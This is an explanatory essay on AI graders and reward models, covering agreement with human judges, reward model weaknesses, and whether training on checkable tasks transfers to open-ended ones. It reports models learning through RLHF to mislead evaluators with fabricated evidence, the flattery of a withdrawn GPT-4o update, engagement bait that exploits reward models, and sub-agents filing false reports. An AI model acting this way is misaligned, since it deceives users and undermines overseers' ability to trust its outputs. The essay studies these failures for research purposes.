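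Comparing scores from different tests can hide how much judges have improved since 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.0% on the first *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), only slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on the newer test. But GPT-4o, which scored 71.5% on the first test, scores about 12 points lower on the newer one.

For text, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives models four answers to a prompt, only one of them right, so guessing would score 25%. Two Skywork reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.1% (the 2024 version) and 84.1% (the 2025 version), so the gain must come from how Skywork trained them. Among general-purpose models from the first half of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.4%, Claude Opus 4 76.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. Opus 4 was better than 3.7 Sonnet at spotting factual errors (82.7% compared with 73.3%) but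 worse at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on one letter (41.9% compared with 54.4%). These scores measure correctness more than agreement with human judges, because the labels come largely from programs, cross-checks between models and manual verification. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison.

Several other studies do report how often people agreed with each other on the same material. The table below draws on the professional work that Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to compare, the graded answers in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the criteria in *MKA*, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour.

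| Judgement | Year | Model agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which piece of professional work is better | 2025 | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Scores for business answers, within ten points | 2026 | 40% | 46.7% |
| Whether a chatbot's reply breaks a given rule | 2026 | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Whether professional work meets a narrow criterion | 2026 | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The model's agreement with people is within seven points of people's agreement with each other on every task, but the gaps aren't equally important. On chatbot behaviour, the human figure rests on 90 comparisons, so the 2.2-point gap amounts to two verdicts. On the narrow criteria, people almost never disagreed with each other, and the model disagreed with them nearly 20 times as often. The business grader was also 6.4 points more generous than people on average. The tasks are too different to show a trend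 over time, and agreement seems to depend at least as much on how narrow the question is as on how recent the model is.

A model can also match people on a task where their own agreement is too low to be useful. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 on comprehensiveness and 0.11 on conciseness. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings correlated with the human consensus at 0.16 and 0.24. According to the paper, the human figures are low because most ratings were within a point of each other. If nearly every answer gets a 4, the ratings can't show whether people or models can tell the answers apart.

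Measured agreement also depends on which human standard is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found a median agreement with experts of 83% (range 66% to 96%). One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the first measure counts every such case as agreement.

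### During a training run

Benchmarks measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 90% of ordinary pairs, but on only 30% of pairs in which one answer is wrong and confidently argued. If 2% of pairs are like this before training, overall agreement is

$$0.98 \times 90\% + 0.02 \times 30\% \approx 89\%$$

Confident wrong answers earn high rewards, so the policy writes more of them. Once they appear in 40% of pairs, the grader's agreement with human judges has fallen to 66%. The grader hasn't changed, and it would still score 89% on the original test.

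Some reward models have weaknesses like this. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested several on RM-Bench, whose hardest pairs measure whether a model picks the factually correct answer over one with a more appealing style. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it chose correctly in 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal pairs and 42.1% of hard pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. A policy that learned to polish wrong answers would produce the kind of pair that this model often gets wrong.

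Training results also suggest that a reward model's score on fixed answers is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues designed their benchmark to predict training results better, but they still warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model. In their experiments, a policy could do significantly worse if its reward model came from a different model family than its own.

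The direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the grader on them. Developers should also measure how often people agree with each other on those answers. OpenAI's early summarisation project found that people agree less often when both answers come from the same trained policy, so a grader's agreement with people could fall during training simply because the comparisons had become harder for everyone.

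### As people's own standards change

Readers who liked tidy lists and cheerful summaries in 2023 might be tired of them by now, but a reward model trained on their earlier choices would still reward them. People could also come to see a chatbot's style as good writing, and agreement between models and people would then rise without the models improving.

The evidence for either change is limited and indirect. Juzek and Ward's raters slightly avoided abstracts with the word "nuanced", perhaps because they had learned to associate it with chatbots, but nobody had tested the same raters before chatbots were common. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about an update it withdrew, OpenAI acknowledges that it gave too much weight to users' immediate feedback and too little to the way people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that users' first reactions can differ from their later ones, but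 not that people's idea of a good answer has changed.

A researcher could test this by asking the same people to judge the same pairs of answers every year and recording how much they use chatbots. None of the studies discussed so far did that. A benchmark with fixed labels can't detect the change, because it measures agreement with people's opinions at the time of labelling.

### Can training teach a model to mislead its judges?

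Even perfect agreement with human judges would be a poor target if the judges approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to spot. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

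The researchers trained the reading policy with two reward models. One predicted human judgements of similar arguments, and the other predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
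|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading policies produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. With the first reward in the table, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the trained policy's answers, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. A probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the trained policy's programs.

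In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training set-up. The software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except how persuasive an argument sounded.

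They reran the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason first. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. They then shortened the stories for the policy again and hid them from the reward model, keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else, such as the older model, contributed to the original decline in accuracy.

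This is only a partial replication, because Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about 30% of problem descriptions cut short.

Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to check it. The second argument has some merit, since hurried raters do judge arguments they haven't checked. But a developer would normally let the policy read the story it has to answer questions about, and the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice.

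The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a policy after it is trained on rewards that don't track correctness, but they don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often. Agreement with human judges is a reasonable target when they can recognise a good answer in the time they have. For work they can't check, predicting their approval more accurately may only make the errors more convincing.

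### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that optimised for users' reactions. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

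OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward, because people who enjoy being agreed with will give a thumbs-up in a trial as readily as in training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the user results, a decision it later called wrong.

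OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake doesn't give the weight of the thumbs signal or compare the update with a version trained without that signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. But users' preferences in the trial were clearly a poor guide to whether the update was good, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Another option is to have experts rate specific qualities instead of asking users what they like. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) did this for emotional support, using separate scales called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Two experts agreed well on the first two, with weighted kappas of 0.80 and 0.69. Two model judges reached 0.63 to 0.72 across all three scales, but they were compared with the experts' average, which is easier to match than one expert's ratings. Separate scales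 could let a developer reward a reply for comforting the user without also rewarding it for agreeing with everything the user said.

### Learning from conversations

Users also reply in their own words, and these replies can be more informative than a thumbs-up. For example, someone who replies that a program crashes on an empty list has tried the answer. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on such replies from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

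Most replies contained no usable feedback. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. GPT-OSS-120B sorted replies into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers discarded those that remained neutral after a search for implied approval. This left about 186,000 labelled answers on a scale from 1, for outright rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. If $y$ is the user's level, the reward for an answer is the expected level:

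$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score is designed to be comparable across prompts.

The 8-billion-parameter version predicted human preferences slightly less accurately than the best of eight other reward models (62.5% compared with 64.6%). But it was the best at picking factually correct answers (65.6% compared with 64.4%) and on RM-Bench's hard pairs (69.7% compared with 62.8%). Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about answers that are long but wrong. If so, feedback from people who use an answer may follow quality more closely than a rater's first impression does.

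Users also complain about answers they should have received, such as a justified refusal of a dangerous request. GPT-OSS-120B identified 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and the researchers corrected the labels. In a smaller version of the reward model, this raised accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but accuracy on harmless prompts that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The reward model's standard for refusals therefore depended heavily on which complaints another model flagged as unjustified.

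Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with an online form of direct preference optimisation. Throughout training, the policy wrote new answers in groups of eight, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each group. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an older reward model picked the answers. Training on pairs collected beforehand raised it only to 58.6. The researchers think these pairs stopped matching the policy's answers as it changed, though the pairs also came from groups of four answers instead of eight. The biggest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges.

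They did not try full reinforcement learning, so we don't know how well this reward model would hold up against a policy exploiting it. Their method also discards most of what users wrote. For example, a message saying that a program crashes on an empty list becomes a 2 on a four-point scale, so the policy learns that the answer was bad but not what was wrong with it.

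## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

A developer who distrusts every grader for essays and research plans could instead train a model on mathematics and code and hope that the benefits carry over. A model that has learned to check its algebra might also check its arguments. Open-ended tasks might then need no reward of their own, and the faults of rubrics and reward models would matter much less.

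Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, 2026). He draws an analogy with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. Even so, his main remaining doubt about his ten-year forecast concerns tasks nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Anthropic would profit if the forecast came true.

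Patel replied that people improve at tasks whether or not the reward is verifiable, so the emphasis on verification suggests that models generalise less well than people do. He also asked why companies build environments for single programs such as Slack if models will soon have general skills. Amodei answered that developers want a variety of environments because this produces generalisation.

Doubters expect models to improve mainly at what the grader scored. Rewarding correct final answers encourages habits that produce them, but doesn't directly encourage clear explanations or interesting questions. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) argues that reasoning learned this way generalises poorly to tasks such as outlining an essay. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that much of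 the learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real work. He agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks is the kind of evidence to watch for.

### From mathematics to conversation

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined over 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and found that only some had also improved on other tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that four mathematics-trained models had average scores of 8 to 37 points across three chat tests and one creative writing test. Their own models, trained to reason on chat prompts with a reward model as the grader, averaged 42 to 54.

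Those models differ in more than their rewards, since some had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The paper's tables allow a closer comparison between versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged about −5 (scores on one of the tests can go as low as −100). Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average to 25.5, and reinforcement learning on chat raised it to 35.3. Mathematics training therefore produced about three quarters as much gain as chat training, although part of that gain may come only from learning to write a complete answer, which base models often fail to do.

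In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and about 5,000 prompts each, and varied the prompts and the grader separately. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. The grader was either a check against the known answer or a Skywork reward model that was never given one. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH-500 and HumanEval (a coding test) have checkable answers, while a language model judges the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

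| Prompts and grader | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

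One way to read these figures is to ask how much of the gain from direct training a policy gets from training on something else:

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{transfer}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

For mathematics with an answer check, $T$ is 45% (25.6/56.9) on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. In the other direction, chat training achieved 93% of the gain on MATH-500. More checkable data didn't close the gap. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

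Both the hope and the doubt are therefore partly right, at least for chat, but the doubt is incomplete, because the training prompts mattered as well as the grader. With the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose to 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and to 61.2 after training on chat prompts, so the policy also needed to train on requests that leave room for better and worse answers. Later training can undo some of the gain. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat policy further on mathematics, its score fell to 52.2.

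The judge and the reward model may share preferences that people don't, which would inflate the score for direct training and make transfer look weaker. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores and smaller gaps but kept the same order. It is also unclear how much the policies learned new skills rather than starting to use ones they already had. About 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the MATH-500 score to 76.4, and Qwen models have improved on mathematics even with random rewards. None of the eight main runs used random rewards as a control.

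Reasoning can help with open-ended requests when training rewards it on such requests. Bhaskar and colleagues trained matched policies with and without a chain of thought, using the same reward model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat average was 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without. The reasoning policies also exploited the reward model in subtler ways, using "engagement bait" instead of bullet lists.

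### Learning from weaker labels and easier problems

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who can't judge the best work of a system more capable than they are. The strong model often ended up more accurate than its supervisor, which *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes to the strong model's better internal representations.

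Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*. It has the same form as $T$, with the weak model's accuracy as the start and training on correct labels as the direct route. If the weak model scores 60%, training on correct labels would give 80%, and the student reaches 72%, then the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

Results vary greatly with the task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used GPT-2 as the weak model on three sets of questions. An earlier method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions and 27% on commonsense ones, but −11% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, meaning the strong model did worse than GPT-2. The new method predicts whether the strong model can already answer a question, and raised these figures to 65%, 35% and 15%. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on the model's activations to predict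 which weak labels are reliable, much like the probes in an earlier section.

The more serious problem comes when the new tasks differ from the training tasks. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the basic method then fails, and often leaves the strong model worse than its supervisors. Their remedy takes labels from several weak models and learns how much weight to give each. It did over 30% better than the alternatives on shifted tasks. Moving from checkable to uncheckable tasks is a large shift of this kind. Learning which supervisor to trust would be harder there, because no one has correct labels to compare against.

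*Easy-to-hard generalisation* starts with good labels, but only for problems easy enough for people to judge. In a small example from Yin and colleagues' runs, training on ordinary competition problems raised accuracy on the harder AIME exams from 7.7% to 14.3%. However, the criterion for success was the same at both levels. That is also true of a proof too long for a person to check, which is still either valid or not, but it may not be true of a choice between two research directions.

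### Research with and without a score

Research is a useful example because some parts of it are easy to check. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fully reproduced 78.0% of 54 published papers from their data and code, while OpenAI's Codex reproduced 35.8%. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to beat published methods on 20 scientific benchmarks, each with a fixed metric. All four did so on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest mean improvement, 10.4%, though three benchmarks accounted for well over half of that.

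Scores fall when agents have to make a discovery themselves. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published results across ten sciences. The best agent averaged 21.5, which the paper calls far from reliable.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with no fixed target. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was given before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and access to the web. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out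 of 6.

The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Both authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The table separates parts of the work by how easy they are to check.

| Part of the work | Cheap to check? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting experiments to run | Yes | Fixed every obstacle but one |
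| Reporting results that match the data | Mostly | Caught five false reports by their own sub-agents |
| Staying within nine pages | Yes | Both papers ran over |
| Using the budget | Yes | Both left more than half of the model credits unspent |
| Choosing data that can answer the question | No | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Deciding when to drop an idea | No | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours |

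The failures on uncheckable parts fit the doubters' view. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. David Africa, one of the reviewers, said its ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". But the agents also failed on page counts and budgets, even though a one-line program can count pages and they could check their remaining budget at any time. Those failures suggest that a project lasting several days is difficult in its own right.

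The agents also received automatic reviews throughout. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may judge research better than they can produce it, in which case the reviews could serve as a training reward. But they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

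A different automatic reviewer, used in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), gave accepted human submissions to a leading conference an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. Because that gap is so small, the 5.45 average for papers by Claude Code is weak evidence that they are close to human quality.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The core team, which includes Narayanan, is openly sceptical of rapid self-improvement. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables reproduced most of the failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. No person attempted the questions in six days, so nobody knows how a good researcher would have scored under the same limits. The experiment shows uneven ability, but it can't show that transfer from checkable tasks failed, because Anthropic hasn't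 published how it rewarded Opus 4.8 in training.

### How a pass mark hides progress

Two flat rejections could also hide improvement. The reproduction test mentioned in the first section, which gave one task to 12 models released over three years, shows how.

The task was to rebuild an experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI systems. A small network classifies a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each plans its moves with a search program. The tester wrote 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

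The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed on a pass/fail measure until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear at once. GPT-4o left the hard parts empty or got the search wrong. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a working search, in one of three attempts. Its successor o3 got nearly everything right but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the opponents into partners. All three GPT-5.6 attempts succeeded.

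A simple calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability $p$ and must meet all of them to pass, so its pass rate is $p^{14}$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the average number of requirements met rises from 8.4 to 11.2, but the pass rate rises only from 0.1% to 4%. At $p = 0.95$, the pass rate is 49%.

Models' ability to choose research questions might be improving in the same hidden way, but this test isn't evidence of that. A reproduction has a known right answer, and the 14 requirements measure how close a model gets to it. The original paper also dates from 2018, so later models may have seen more discussion of it. Goel and colleagues used rubrics to set similar requirements for research plans, but plans could meet more of those requirements each year without the underlying ideas getting any better.

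### How a pass mark hides failure

Passing test results can also be misleading. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for 95 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, and came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, and for the main analysis they saw only patches that passed the tests.

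The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still 24 points lower than scores based on the tests, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug.

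In an earlier METR comparison, staff members reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks. This study improved on it by using maintainers who knew the code as reviewers and human patches as a baseline. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise. Newer models may also do better.

The trend in approval matters more for transfer than the gap between approval and test scores. Approval rose along with test scores, though by an estimated 9.6 points a year less. It would have stayed flat if training on tests improved only what tests measure. The 9.6-point difference is uncertain, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date. The rise in approval doesn't prove transfer, since developers may have rewarded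 code quality directly.

The maintainers' yes-or-no decisions also hid progress. The approval rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

### What a good transfer experiment would need

A convincing experiment would train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, a second copy directly on the open-ended task, and a third with random rewards. Yin and colleagues included the first two. The third would show how much of the improvement comes from training of any kind.

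The final judges should be people who had no part in the reward, and they should give scores on a scale as well as pass-or-fail verdicts. They should also grade human work mixed in with the models' work, without knowing which is which. METR included human patches that had already been accepted, which showed how strict the maintainers were. A few good human papers among the agents' drafts would have shown whether the automatic reviewers could recognise quality.

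The tasks should be unpublished, and there should be more than two. If an agent had a 50% chance of acceptance on each paper, two papers would both be rejected 25% of the time. If twenty out of twenty papers were rejected, we could be 95% confident that the agent's acceptance rate was below about 14%. At Kirgis and colleagues' budget, twenty questions would cost up to $60,000 in model use for each copy, plus the cost of experiments and days of expert reviewing.

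Access may be a bigger obstacle than money. The researchers who controlled the training rewards used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, which are probably too weak to carry out a research project. The companies whose agents can carry one out don't let outsiders vary the training, so for now only those companies could run the full experiment.
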